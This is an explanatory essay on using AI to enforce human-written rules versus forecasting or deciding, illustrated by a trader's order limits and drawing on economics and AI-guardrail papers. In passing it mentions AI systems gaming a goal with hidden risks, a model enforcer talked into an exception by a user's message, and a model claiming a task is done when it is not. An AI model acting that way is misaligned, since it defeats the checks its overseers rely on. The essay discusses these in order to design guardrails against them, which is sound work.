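# AI that enforces human rules, compared with AI that forecasts or decides

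## What does it mean to use AI to enforce rules rather than to predict?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system can take part in a decision in at least three ways. A *rule enforcer*, such as a payment filter that stops transfers to people on a sanctions list, checks an input or proposed action against rules that humans stated beforehand, then passes it, blocks it or refers it to someone. A *forecaster*, such as a weather model, gives a prediction or risk score and leaves the action to someone else. A *decision-maker*, such as a program that picks and buys shares without asking anyone, chooses the action itself in cases that no fixed rule settles.

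One name for using AI to enforce human rules is "AI as a commitment device", after the idea in economics that people can restrict their own future choices. The phrase is not specific to one school of thought, and relevant work is spread across economics, law, medicine, finance and computer science. The question is whether AI in this role carries fewer risks than AI that forecasts or decides. The two most important risks here are that the system works toward something its users did not want and that people trust it more than they should.

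### One order and three systems

Take a trader who runs a $5 million account and has lost money before by chasing falling shares. On a quiet Sunday she writes three rules for herself:

1. No order above $250,000.
2. No new position after a 2% loss in the day.
3. No order without a size and a price limit (the most she will pay, or the least she will accept).

On Tuesday afternoon the account is down $70,000, or 1.4%. A stock she follows has just dropped to $40, and she enters an order to buy 8,000 shares at no more than that price, or $320,000 in total.

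A rule enforcer compares the $320,000 order with the $250,000 limit, blocks the order, and records it with the time and the rule. It doesn't assess whether the share will recover, so an order for 6,000 shares, at $240,000, goes through even if buying them is foolish. If the trader types "get me some more if it dips", the enforcer returns the message and requests a size and a price. Once the day's loss reaches $100,000, it blocks any order that opens a new position.

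Given the same order, an AI that forecasts might return a 55% chance that the share closes higher on Friday. She can then buy all 8,000 shares or none. An AI that decides works from a broad instruction, such as "grow the account without wild risks", and uses her order as at most one more piece of information. It might buy 3,000 shares, wait an hour, or sell.

| Role | Who sets the criterion | Who acts | What counts as an error |
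|---|---|---|---|
| Rule enforcer | The trader, in advance | The trader, unless the system stops or returns the order | Blocking an order that should go through, or passing one that breaks a rule |
| Forecaster | The trader, once she has the forecast | The trader | Forecasts that do not match what happens |
| Decision-maker | The system, under a broad goal | The system | An action that serves the goal worse than another one would have |

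The errors also differ in how easily anyone can find them. With the order and the rule in hand, a colleague can check the enforcer's work the same afternoon. A single 55% forecast is much harder to fault, since a fall in the share is quite compatible with it; someone has to collect many such forecasts and see whether about 55% of them came true. Judging the decision-maker takes a comparison with trades that never happened. (A profit does not settle the matter, because reckless trades sometimes pay.)

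Research on court risk scores formally separates forecasting from deciding. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses one symbol for the algorithm's prediction about a defendant, which is all a forecaster supplies, another for the guideline that maps each possible prediction to a recommended decision, and a third for the judge's decision, which may rely on information the algorithm never had.

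Under the European Securities and Markets Authority's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), software counts as algorithmic trading if it sets even one feature of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity, even if a trader must authorise the order before it is sent. Software that only tells a trader about an opportunity does not count, provided a human also handles the execution. It seems right to distinguish AI that enforces rules, forecasts or decides in the same way, and to treat a system as deciding even if a human must approve its decision.

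### Binding oneself, one's staff and one's machines

A *commitment device* is an arrangement made in advance that makes it harder to abandon a chosen course later, or penalizes doing so. In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose singing lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew plug their ears with wax and keep him tied to the mast until the ship has passed the island. The trader's software similarly enforces on Tuesday the rules she set on Sunday.

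Economists use the term more narrowly. *Commitment Contracts* (Bryan, Karlan and Nelson, 2009) defines a commitment device as an arrangement that restricts a person's future choices by making some of them more expensive, "perhaps infinitely expensive", and that meets two further conditions. The person must want help carrying out a plan that they themselves are liable to break, rather than protection against price changes or other people. The arrangement must also have no strategic purpose toward others. A season pass to the opera can be a commitment device for someone who hopes to become more cultured, but a promise to go to the opera so that one's husband misses a football game is not one. Bryan and colleagues point out that one therefore has to know the person's motive, not just the terms of the arrangement, to tell whether it is a commitment device.

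So the same software may or may not meet the definition. When the trader installs the three rules on her own account, they are a commitment device in the strict sense. Software that limits screen time works the same way. *SwitchTube* (Lukoff, Rao and colleagues, 2023) describes a person who expects to give in later and so relies on a tool to enforce their goal.

Now suppose that she works for a brokerage that imposes the three rules on everyone at her desk. The code is the same, but she did not choose the limits, and the firm is protecting itself from someone else. In the MIT lecture *Time Preferences (Applications) II*, the economist Frank Schilbach told his students that the quizzes that made them keep up with the reading were not clearly a commitment device, because the students had no choice about taking them.

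Much of what people call self-binding may really be an attempt to bind others. The political theorist Jon Elster once treated constitutions as devices by which societies bind themselves, but he later changed his mind. In *Ulysses Unbound*, Elster (2000) credits much of the change to a remark by the Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip that political actors only ever want to tie other people's hands, never their own. Elster finds this too stark but closer to the truth than his old view, and he notes that Ulysses put wax in the rowers' ears as well as having himself bound.

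The rules can also constrain another machine. Suppose the trader hands the account to an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, and applies her three limits to its trades before they reach the market. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) describes such an arrangement, in which users write custom rules for an agent, including when it must ask for approval, and these rules override any setting that lets the agent approve its own actions. The risk now comes from the agent, so this is not a commitment device in the strict sense either.

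However, if her rule for large orders is "ask me first", it restrains only the agent. The request reaches her on Tuesday afternoon, when she is in the mood that the Sunday rules were supposed to guard against. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) calls the design of such permissions a "commitment-design problem" because a standing rule can either settle a question in advance or only postpone it.

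The distinction matters because success in one case is weak evidence about the others. A person who chose her own limit has some reason to want it to hold, while an employee may have a bonus that depends on getting around it, and a software agent may try every route that its task rewards. Even the strict case raises the question of when binding is worthwhile. In *Ulysses Unbound*, an essay that shares Elster's title, Pelc (2026) asks how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust.

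### Rules and standards

A rule enforcer needs something definite to enforce. Lawyers distinguish a *rule*, which fixes its content in advance ("at most 50 km/h"), from a *standard*, which leaves someone to judge what it requires in each case ("drive with care"). In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes the two by when they get their content, which is before people act for a rule and afterwards for a standard. He separates this from how detailed a law is, since both rules and standards can be long and intricate.

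In *Rules and the Rule of Law*, the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer (1991) imagines a police officer who may cite only drivers going above 55 miles per hour. She can determine how fast a car is going, but she cannot choose the limit or excuse a driver who exceeds it, so her job is roughly that of a rule enforcer. If she were told instead to "ensure safe driving", she would have to work out for herself what ought to happen in each case, which is roughly the job of a decision-maker.

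"No order above $250,000" is a rule, while "Trade sensibly after a bad day" is a standard. A system that applied the standard would have to determine what counts as sensible, even if its makers called it a compliance tool. Schauer treats the difference between rules and standards as a continuum, and many written rules contain a word or two that calls for judgement. Reading free text is a kind of prediction, so a system that has to interpret messages to enforce a rule does some prediction too.

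A rule is a generalisation that serves some purpose, but it never fits that purpose perfectly. In Schauer's example, a restaurant's "no dogs" rule is over-inclusive because it keeps out a well-behaved guide dog, and under-inclusive because it doesn't keep out bears and pigs. Someone who treats it as a rule of thumb will admit the guide dog. But a rule in Schauer's full sense provides a reason to follow its terms even when the result is wrong given the rule's purpose. The trader wants her software to apply her rule this strictly on Tuesday, though it will also annoy her when she has a good reason to depart from the rule.

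### Blocks and their errors

When software enforces a rule, a *hard block* stops an action, and the person under the constraint cannot override it. A *soft block* is a warning that this person can override. Similarly, the *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority to Citigroup Global Markets defines hard blocks as trading limits that individual traders cannot override.

According to ESMA, a mechanism that briefly holds an order but lets the trader or the trading desk release it is not a hard block. Traders should not be able to bypass a hard block by changing its settings or splitting a forbidden order into smaller permitted ones. A third party's consent is not enough to let them through without a thorough review of those settings. Soft blocks have lower thresholds and give early warning. ESMA recommends that dismissing one take some effort, such as retyping the order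 details.

Hardness therefore depends on who holds the keys. If our trader can open a settings page and change $250,000 to $350,000, her hard block is a soft one with an extra step. To make it hard she needs a delay before changes take effect, or another person who controls the settings. An *override*, a decision to let an action through despite a block, then belongs to someone with the authority to make it. (Economists use similar words for something slightly different. Bryan and colleagues call a commitment hard when breaking it brings a large material penalty, and soft when the cost is mainly psychological. Their hardest commitment removes the option altogether, as a hard block does.)

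One of the two kinds of error an enforcer can make is a *false block*, which stops an action that the rules allowed or that deserved an exception. Suppose the trader is down 2% and wants to buy put options, contracts that gain value when a share falls, to protect shares she already owns. This is a new position, so rule 2 blocks it, even though the purchase would reduce her risk. The software applied the rule correctly, but the rule was too broad. If the software had instead miscalculated the day's loss and blocked an ordinary order, that would also be a false block, but the software would need fixing rather than the rule.

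A *missed violation* is an action that breaks the rule but is allowed through. Say the trader places an order for €240,000 when a euro costs $1.10. The order is worth $264,000, but an enforcer that checks only the number and ignores the currency allows it.

If she places two orders of $200,000 for the same share a minute apart, neither breaks rule 1 as she wrote it, so an enforcer that passes both has made no mistake. If she split the order deliberately, she has engaged in *specification gaming*, which means meeting the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose. To prevent this, the rule itself has to change. ESMA, for instance, expects firms that slice large orders to apply their limits to the original order as well as to the pieces.

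### Alignment risk and overreliance

*Alignment risk* is the risk that a system does harm by working toward something other than what its users want. A decision-maker told to grow an account might find that it gets the best monthly figures by taking large risks that rarely show. A forecaster can accurately predict the wrong quantity, such as Friday's price when the trader cares about next year's, or its training may have rewarded forecasts that customers found convincing. A rule enforcer takes its aim from the written rule, so the obvious danger is that following the rule won't always serve the rule's purpose. If the enforcer contains a language model, an AI system trained on text that reads and writes natural language, the model may also fail to apply the rule as written, perhaps because someone's message argued for an exception.

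Comparing the roles on this measure means asking how much harm a system with the wrong aim could do in each before a person noticed, and what that person could check it against. An enforcer that can only block, pass or refer an order has few ways to do damage, but it could still pass a ruinous order or refuse a sale that would have ended a loss.

*Overreliance* means trusting a system more than its accuracy in the case warrants, either by following its errors or by no longer checking. Reliance itself isn't a fault, and most people are right to rely on calculators. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* models a judge whose reliance on recommendations can fall as the judge encounters more prediction errors. Reliance should work this way, and it becomes overreliance when accuracy falls but trust stays high. Researchers can measure overreliance by how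 often people follow the system when it is wrong and how much less they check for themselves once they have it.

A trader who relies too much on a forecaster buys because the screen showed 55%. If she relies too much on an AI that makes decisions, she stops looking at the account. Overreliance on a rule enforcer is easier to overlook, and it begins when she reads "passed" as "approved". A pass on her $240,000 order means that it breaks none of her three rules, and none of those rules covers whether the company is going bankrupt.

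### Systems that mix the roles

Few real systems only enforce rules or only predict. If the trader adds a fourth rule, "no purchase when the model estimates more than a 20% chance of a 10% fall this week", she sets the threshold, but a forecast determines which orders the rule blocks. The enforcer can then apply her rule correctly and still block the wrong orders if the forecasts are bad.

Economic models of algorithm-assisted decisions describe other mixtures. In *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (Xu, 2024), the principal (the party in charge) designs a predictive algorithm, then either acts directly on its output or leaves the choice to an agent who knows more but may want something else. When the principal acts directly on the forecast, the forecast nearly determines the decision. *Decision-aid or Controller?* (2023) describes an algorithm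 that formally only advises, but learns how the human decision-maker behaves and shapes its recommendations to bring about the result its owner prefers. Its official role is forecasting, but it is partly a decision-maker because its owner sets the criterion for the result.

A system can also apply fixed rules to some cases and leave the rest to human discretion. In *Adversarial Elicitation* (2026), an algorithm follows a plan fixed in advance with probability χ, and otherwise a human decides. The system is fully automatic at χ = 1, and humans decide everything at χ = 0. The trader has this kind of arrangement if her software settles clear orders and sends unclear ones to a colleague. Its safety then depends partly on how the colleague decides and how many orders the colleague receives.

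## When is it better to bind yourself to a rule than to judge each case?

Someone who follows a rule can't use everything she knows when a case comes up. So if our trader binds herself on Sunday, she needs a reason to expect that her judgement on Tuesday will be worse, or that other people will take advantage of it. Economists have studied both possibilities, and how much freedom a good rule should leave.

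### Temptation

A person is *time-inconsistent* if she makes a plan and then wants to abandon it when the moment comes, although she has learned nothing new. Economists often describe this with the *beta-delta model*. If an action brings her benefits or costs of u₀ today, u₁ tomorrow and u₂ the day after, its value to her today is

u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + …)

Delta (δ) represents ordinary patience and reduces the value of a reward by the same proportion for each further day of delay. Beta (β), a number between 0 and 1, reduces the value of every reward that isn't immediate. Someone with a beta of 1 has no special preference for the present.

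Suppose, for illustration, that beta is 0.7 and delta is 1, and that a task costs 10 on the day she does it and pays 12 the day after. The day before, both the cost and the payoff are in the future, so the task is worth 0.7 × (−10 + 12) = +1.4, and she plans to do it. On the day, the cost is immediate and beta shrinks only the payoff, so the task is worth −10 + 0.7 × 12 = −1.6, and she skips it. With a beta of 1, it would have been worth +2 at both times. Ordinary impatience can't cause this reversal, because without beta the value on the day before is delta times the value on the day, so the two always have the same sign.

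A penalty for skipping the task can fix the problem if it exceeds 1.6 and falls on the same day. If she pays it a day later, it has to exceed 1.6 / 0.7, or about 2.3, because she discounts the penalty too. She has to know her own beta to set the penalty correctly. If she believes it is 0.8 rather than 0.7, she expects the task to be worth −0.4 on the day, so a same-day penalty of 1 seems large enough. When the day comes, she skips the task anyway and pays the penalty, which leaves her worse off than she would have been without it.

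A hard block avoids this failure because it removes the option instead of putting a price on it. But it only works against the temptation to do something, such as buying a share. It can't make someone do what she is putting off. Software can do some tasks for her, such as selling a share once it falls to a set price (a stop-loss order), but not others, such as going to the dentist.

### Other people's expectations

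Rules can also help someone who has no weakness of will. In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, Kydland and Prescott (1977) consider a government that has a fixed, agreed goal and knows the size and timing of its policies' effects. They show that the government can still do worse by choosing the best policy in each situation than by following a rule, because people act today on what they expect it to do later. They received the 2004 Nobel Prize partly for this work.

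One of their examples is a flood plain. It would be best if nobody built houses there, but once the houses exist, it is best to protect them with dams and levees. A government that judges each case will therefore protect the houses, and people who know this will build there. If the government could bind itself never to protect the area, and people believed it, they would live elsewhere. Patents raise the same problem. Once an invention exists, the efficient policy is to let everyone use it, but inventors who expected that policy would have less reason to invent.

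Their main example is inflation. In their model,

unemployment = natural rate + λ × (expected inflation − actual inflation)

where λ is a positive constant. Inflation therefore reduces unemployment only if it is higher than people expected. A policymaker who takes expectations as given has a reason to create some extra inflation. But people anticipate this, and their expectations rise until there is no surprise left. The country ends up with high inflation, and unemployment is no lower than it would have been with stable prices.

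Kydland and Prescott also simulated a government that used a tax credit to stabilise investment. The government estimated how firms behaved, chose the best policy assuming they would keep behaving that way, and repeated the process after they had adjusted. In one simulation, the economy improved for two rounds but then got worse, ending up clearly worse off than if the government had left the credit alone. In another, the swings in the economy grew with every round.

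They recommend rules that are simple and easy to understand, so that everyone can see when a policymaker departs from them. They also suggest that Congress legislate such rules two years before they take effect. This is a longer version of the delay that would stop our trader from raising her own limit on a Tuesday afternoon.

A rule like this is not a commitment device by Bryan and colleagues' strict definition, because its purpose is to influence other people. A resolution not to build levees also deters people only if they know about it, whereas the trader's limit helps her even if nobody else has heard of it.

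### How much freedom to leave

Simple models of temptation imply that people should give up all their later choices. This is too extreme if they will learn something useful in the meantime. Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, study a person who divides a sum of money between spending now (c) and saving for later (k), and who doesn't yet know how pressing her present needs will be (θ). In advance, she wants to maximise

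θU(c) + W(k)

where U and W measure her satisfaction from spending now and from having savings later. When the time comes, she instead maximises

θU(c) + βW(k)

Only she can observe θ, so nobody else can tell a real need from a temptation.

Dividing the second expression by β shows that a tempted person with need θ spends as much as an untempted person with need θ/β would. Suppose again that β is 0.7, and that her need will be either 0.9 or 1.1. When it is 0.9, she acts as if it were 0.9 / 0.7 = 1.29, which is more than 1.1. The best arrangement then sets one amount for both cases. If her need will instead be either 0.6 or 1.4, she acts as if the smaller need were 0.86, which is still well below 1.4, and the best arrangement lets her spend more when the need is large. So the stronger the temptation is compared with the real differences between cases, the stricter the rule should be.

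Amador and colleagues find that when needs can take any value within a range, the best arrangement always includes a minimum level of savings. Under some conditions on how likely the different needs are, this minimum is the only rule, and the saver chooses freely above it. Letting her go below it has no benefit, because she would then be spending more than she would have approved in advance for any need. The trader's first rule is similar, since it lets her choose any order up to $250,000. Amador and colleagues also apply their result to caps on government spending, and Halac and Yared extend the analysis to governments facing economic shocks that persist from one period to the next.

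The compromise is necessary only because outsiders can't observe and verify her need. If they could, she could agree in advance to spend more in exactly the cases that warrant it, and temptation would not affect her spending.

### A test for exceptions

A rough calculation can show whether a rule should allow exceptions. Suppose that a share p of the requests for an exception are sound. Blocking a sound one costs L, and allowing an unsound one costs H. Refusing every request costs p × L on average, and granting every request costs (1 − p) × H. A strict rule is therefore better when

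p × L < (1 − p) × H, which is the same as p < H / (L + H)

If a refused hedge costs the trader $1,000 on average and a reckless trade costs her $400, she should refuse all exceptions when fewer than about 29% (400 / 1,400) of her requests are sound.

This compares the strict rule with granting everything, but a good reviewer could do better than either. Say that a colleague grants 90% of the sound requests and 30% of the unsound ones. These are the costs of 100 requests:

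| Policy | 10% of requests sound | 20% sound | 40% sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse all | $10,000 | $20,000 | $40,000 |
| Grant all | $36,000 | $32,000 | $24,000 |
| Colleague reviews each | $11,800 | $11,600 | $11,200 |

The strict rule now beats review only when fewer than about 12% of requests are sound. Counting the colleague's time would raise this figure. More importantly, the result holds only if the reviewer doesn't share the trader's temptation. If the trader reviews her own requests on a bad afternoon, she will probably grant nearly all of them, so the second row is again the relevant comparison.

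The test also uses averages, so it can miss a rare refusal that ruins someone. And it treats p as fixed, although making exceptions easier to get may attract more requests. If most of the extra requests are unsound, p falls as the rule becomes more lenient, so a share measured under a strict rule will make leniency look better than it is.

### What field experiments have found

In theory, some people will want to restrict themselves and will benefit from it. To test this, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, worked with a rural bank in the Philippines to offer 710 randomly chosen clients a savings account that blocked withdrawals until the client reached a date or an amount they had chosen. Although the account paid the same 4% interest as an ordinary one, 202 clients (28%) opened it. Consistent with the theory, women whose survey answers showed more impatience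 about the present than about the future were about 16 percentage points more likely to open one, but the effect for men was small and not statistically significant.

After a year, the average savings of everyone offered the account, including those who declined, had risen by 411 pesos (about $8) more than in the control group. The difference was about 81% of their average starting balance, but the estimate was imprecise and significant only at the 10% level. Half of the new accounts still held only the minimum opening deposit, so a minority of clients accounted for most of the gain. After two and a half years, the difference had shrunk to 33% and was no longer statistically significant.

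The account allowed emergency withdrawals, but clients had to bring a hospital bill, a death certificate or an official document showing that they had moved away. This resembles the verified need in Amador and colleagues' model, since a tempted client can't easily produce a hospital bill. Nobody used these exceptions in the first six months. Clients also seem to have been content with the restriction, as they chose to renew 109 of the 110 accounts that reached their date within the year.

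Other devices leave the tempting option open and charge for it. Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) tested one with smokers in the Philippines, who could put their own money into an account for six months and then take a urine test for nicotine. The bank returned the money to those who passed and gave everyone else's to charity. Of the smokers offered this contract, 11% signed, staking an average of 550 pesos, about a fifth of a month's income. In surprise tests after a year, when no money was at stake, smokers who had been offered the contract were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than the control group, whose pass rate was between 9% and 15%. But 66% of those who signed failed to quit. (Two of the three researchers had ties to stickK, which offers commitment contracts online.) J-PAL's *CARES Commitment Savings for Smoking Cessation in the Philippines* points out that the money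 may not explain the whole effect, because some of the smokers also had frequent contact with deposit collectors.

The clearest warning comes from a trial of HIV testing in Malawi. Derksen, Kerwin and colleagues (*Appointments*, 2021) recruited 1,232 men at bars in the city of Zomba. One group could stake $1.38, roughly 80% of the country's daily income per person, on visiting a clinic within about two months. A second could make an appointment, with a reminder call and no penalty for missing it. A third had both options, and a control group had neither.

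Fifty-one percent of all the men wanted the financial device. It raised the testing rate 8 percentage points above the control group's 11%, but 59% of those who enrolled lost their stake. Appointments raised the rate by 16 points, and the combination by 18. Appointments also worked best for the men who had wanted the financial device, which suggests that expecting the clinic to notice an absence can help a person keep to a plan. Reminders probably helped too, since testing in the other groups fell to almost nothing within about two weeks, while men with appointments kept coming for much longer.

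In the earlier health studies that Derksen and colleagues reviewed, an average of 65% of participants lost their stake. We would expect this if many people know that they are prone to temptation but underestimate how strong it is, like the person who thinks her beta is 0.8. Demand for a commitment device is therefore poor evidence that it will help the people who want it. A hard block at least doesn't fine people who try to break their own rule, though it can still prevent the occasional good exception.

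Software that limits screen time is closer to an AI rule enforcer, because it checks actions as they happen. Lukoff and colleagues cite research in which people who tried to resist using media failed 76% of the time, compared with about 30% for smoking and for alcohol. In a review of 367 self-control tools, about 60% of those for Android phones blocked apps. Stricter tools generally reduce screen time more, but they also frustrate people, who may then abandon them. Users of one system tended to start with demanding restrictions and gradually switch to easier ones.

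One problem with a time limit is that it only crudely reflects what people want. Lukoff and colleagues surveyed 606 YouTube users and found that about half of the changes they wanted concerned what they watched, such as more educational videos, while only a third were about watching less. So the researchers built an app that let people switch between a version that opened on a search box and one that opened on recommendations. In a trial, 46 people used each of three versions for a week. The switchable version gave them a greater sense of control and satisfaction, and their viewing fitted their goals better. This is encouraging for soft restrictions, but a week is too short to show whether people would drift towards the easier setting.

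### Does better prediction make rules unnecessary?

*Prediction Machines, Insurance, and Protection* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2022) makes the main economic argument against relying on rules. It argues that organisations often follow rules because they can't tell one case from another. If AI can predict which case an organisation is facing, the organisation can choose the right action each time, and following the rule becomes wasteful.

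In their model, a rule means always taking the same action. Suppose that this action suits the situation with probability q. A suitable action pays R and an unsuitable one pays r, so the rule yields qR + (1 − q)r. Someone who instead follows a prediction that is right with probability e gets eR + (1 − e)r, minus a cost k for the attention that this takes. Following the prediction is better when

(e − q) × (R − r) > k

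If the usual action is right 80% of the time, a mistake costs $100, and using the prediction costs $5, the prediction has to be right more than 85% of the time to be better than a rule of always taking the usual action. The rule becomes less attractive as accuracy rises further.

Organisations also take precautions that limit the drawbacks of their rules, and these can hide the benefits of prediction. Agrawal and colleagues give the example of airport terminals. Travellers arrive early because they can't predict traffic and queues, and airports fill the wait with shops and restaurants, so few people notice that better predictions would let them leave home later. In the numerical example, if precautions make the usual action right 90% of the time and reduce the cost of a mistake to $60, the prediction now has to be right more than 98% of the time to displace the rule. Organisations can therefore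 keep following a rule long after the reason for it has gone. Builders who once had to worry about wolves, as in *The Three Little Pigs*, might keep using brick because the building code requires it.

The argument also applies to the trader, whose $250,000 limit blocks good large orders along with bad ones. She might not need the limit if a forecaster could reliably tell them apart. In the test for exceptions, better information improves the reviewer's decisions, so a strict rule stops being worthwhile at a lower share of sound requests.

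Agrawal and colleagues accept that rules are still attractive in some circumstances, for example when a particular mistake would be catastrophic. A prediction of fire risk will sometimes be wrong, so it may be better to require fire-resistant materials everywhere. Rules also help people coordinate. If one department always does the same thing, another can plan around it without asking. Once the first starts following predictions, the second has to find out what it will do or risk a mismatch.

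However, their model leaves out temptation and conflicts of interest. The decision-maker wants the same thing before and after seeing the prediction, and when there are two decision-makers, both maximise their joint payoff, so there are "no incentive issues". The model's results about prediction therefore apply to rules that make up for ignorance, whereas the rules in the first half of this section have other purposes.

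The task that costs 10 and pays 12 involves no uncertainty, so even a perfect forecaster could tell the person nothing new, and she would still skip it. In the smoking study, Giné and colleagues gave another group of smokers cards with graphic pictures of the harm that smoking does, and found little sign that the cards helped anyone quit. This is only weak evidence that better information doesn't help, since the smokers may have learned little that was new from the cards, and J-PAL reports that a year later fewer than half of them both remembered the cards and knew where they were.

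Kydland and Prescott's argument doesn't depend on ignorance either, as they stress. Better flood forecasts would not stop a government from protecting houses that already exist. If residents became better at predicting the government, they could build on the flood plain with even more confidence. An accurate forecast also won't stop an employee from taking risks with the firm's money if his bonus rewards him for it.

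Whether prediction should replace a rule depends on why the rule exists, and many rules have more than one purpose. The trader could ask herself whether she would still want the limit if she had a reliable forecast at the moment of choice. If not, the limit was a substitute for information, and she can drop it once the forecasts are good enough. If she would still want it because she expects to ignore the forecast after a bad morning, a better forecast will not help much.

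Better information can still improve a rule of this second kind if the enforcer receives it. On Sunday, the trader could amend her second rule so that after a 2% loss she may open a new position only if the software confirms that the position reduces her total risk. She could then buy the put options that the original rule blocked, but still couldn't gamble to win back the morning's losses. This works only if the software measures risk well and she can't get it to change its answer on Tuesday.

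## How does an AI system turn a written rule into a block and a log entry?

The trader's limits can only constrain her if software reliably turns a sentence she wrote on Sunday into a refused order later in the week. Someone has to write the rule and make it executable. The system then reads each input, checks it against the rule, blocks, passes or refers it, and records the result for a person to review later. A language model can do several of these steps, and the risks depend heavily on which ones.

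### One order, step by step

On Thursday the trader types "buy 5,000 more of the chip maker at about $60" into a window that sends orders to her broker. The order is worth about $300,000, which exceeds the limit in her first rule, "No order above $250,000".

That rule leaves a good deal open. It doesn't say whether an order for exactly $250,000 may pass, which exchange rate applies to a foreign share, or what price to use when an order has none. A human assistant would settle such questions as they came up. A program needs the answers beforehand, so either she gives them on Sunday or whoever writes the code will choose for her. The executable version might be:

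value = number of shares × highest price she will pay × exchange rate into dollars

block if value > $250,000

A programmer can write this in a minute, but a company's rulebook may run to hundreds of pages, so some researchers use language models to translate the rules into code. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) describes a loop in which a model drafts policy code from written instructions and reviews the drafts. A separate, deterministic program (one that always gives the same output for the same input) then checks an AI agent's actions against the finished code. On a benchmark of medical tasks, the translated policies covered substantially more of the written instructions than earlier hand-coded rules.

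The translation can go wrong without anyone noticing. In *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026), a model first extracts who may do what, to which resource, under what condition and for what purpose. It then writes the code, which other software compiles and tests. Repeated runs on the same sentence can still produce different programs that are all valid. For the trader, one run might produce "more than $250,000" and another "$250,000 or more". Both programs would run, and only a test with an order for exactly $250,000 would reveal the difference.

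Most of the work therefore goes into testing. Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle (2026), in *Hybrid AI Patterns*, had a model draft a rule from a single policy sentence and tested each draft on six cases that the model couldn't see. All five runs ended with a rule that passed, two of them after one correction. The model repaired 5 of 10 faulty drafts at the first attempt when the error message gave only the symbol the program had expected, and all 10 when the message included the fix. Handschuh and colleagues still have a person adopt the rule, because a draft can pass every test and be wrong in a situation that no test covers. *ToolGuardian* (2026), on a system for vetting the tools that AI agents use, warns that "determinism is not the same as correctness". It recommends scenarios written by independent authors, and mutation tests, in which someone deliberately damages a rule to see whether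 the tests catch it.

Thursday's message is free text, so once the rule is running, the system uses a language model to turn it into fields: buy, 5,000 shares, $60. If the trader had typed the numbers into an order form, the program could have used them without a model. The program also needs facts that she didn't supply, such as the day's loss so far for rule 2, and a faulty data feed can cause errors as bad as those from misreading the message.

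The system multiplies 5,000 shares by $60 and gets $300,000, which is above the limit. The order also breaks rule 3, because "about $60" isn't a proper price limit, and that would normally send it back with a question. The system needs a fixed order of precedence for when rules call for different responses. *Hybrid AI Patterns* describes one option, in which the strictest verdict applies and a check that returns no answer counts as a reason for caution. Here the system blocks the order, which is correct because 5,000 shares would exceed the limit at any price above $50.

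The system then holds the order back and tells the trader why. This is a hard block only if every order must go through the program to reach the broker. If she can place the same order in the broker's own app, the system she built can only warn her.

Finally, the system writes a log entry. At the weekend, the trader or a colleague checks the week's entries for false blocks and missed violations. Any change to the rule gets a new version number and a later start date, so nobody judges Thursday's order by a rule written after it.

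### Rules in the prompt or rules in code

Instead of translating the three rules into code, a developer could paste them into the model's prompt, the instructions it receives with each message. The model then reads the order, applies the rules and outputs "block" or "pass". When the rules run as code, the model only reads text or proposes actions.

A capable model will almost always get an order like Thursday's right under either design. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls the first design "Pretty Please" enforcement, because the prompt makes the desired behaviour more likely but can't guarantee it. The paper recommends a hard mechanism wherever the rule is concrete enough for one. Describing the rules in the prompt still helps, because a model given the limit will waste less time proposing orders that the code then refuses.

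Handschuh and colleagues list a policy that exists only in a prompt as one of their "failure patterns". They object that nobody can test such a policy, review a change to it against past cases, or tell which sentence of it an answer followed. The first two objections seem too strong, because people can run a prompt on test cases, and *PolicyGuard* (2026) reports doing so. PolicyGuard is a filter that uses a model and a plain-language policy to stop sensitive data from reaching AI coding assistants. On 927 test messages, it blocked 96.5% of the violations and 3.0% of the messages that it should have allowed. Refining the policy took about 15 minutes and ten extra lines of text. Code can't easily replace the model, because no formula determines whether a paragraph reveals something confidential.

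The same tests show a weakness of this design. With the policy unchanged, PolicyGuard blocked between 86.4% and 96.5% of violations, depending on which of four language models it used, so it missed between 3.5% and 13.6%. A company that switched to a cheaper model could nearly quadruple its missed violations. Code that compares $300,000 with $250,000, by contrast, gives the same result whichever model read the order. Code is also cheaper to run, because a model that applies the rules costs money for every check.

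### Letting the model read or propose

*Hybrid AI Patterns* lists thirteen ways to combine a language model with rules that run as code. In the "Model as Sensor" pattern, the model turns text into proposed facts, and a rule determines whether to accept each one. In the paper's example, the model extracts the customer, the provider and the governing law from a contract, each with a word-for-word quotation. An ordinary program searches the contract for each quotation. A rule then accepts the proposed fact only if the quotation is there and this kind of document is an accepted source for that kind of fact.

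Applied to the trader, this means that the model must point to "5,000" and "$60" in her message. If it reports 500 shares, the search finds no such number and the system rejects the reading. Had she typed "5000" without the comma, though, a simple text search would find "500" inside it, so the program should compare whole numbers. (Handschuh and colleagues describe the same trap with words, since "not admitted" contains "admitted".)

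In "Model Proposes, Rules Dispose", the model suggests an action, and the rules allow it, refuse it with a reason or narrow the choice. The paper demonstrates this with an assistant that has to tell an applicant which documents a master's programme requires. The assistant may look up the requirements and answer her, but it may not send her an admission offer. If the model proposes an offer, the system refuses and includes the reason in its next request to the model. The system counts the task as complete only when it has a record of a successful look-up, even if the model reports that it has finished. It also limits the number of steps so that the model can't keep trying forever. An AI agent trading on the trader's account could work the same way.

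Five principles, which the paper calls invariants, apply to all thirteen patterns:

1. Text from a model is data. The system never runs rules or code that a model wrote until a check has admitted them.
2. Every answer from a model is a dated observation, which the system stores with the prompt, the model and the inputs.
3. The rules determine which statements count, what happens next and when a task is complete.
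4. The system accepts a statement because of evidence that the rules can check, such as a quotation, and not because the model expressed confidence.
5. A failed call to the model, a reply in the wrong format, a judgement of "unclear" and a fact that nobody knows are four different results, and the system keeps them apart.

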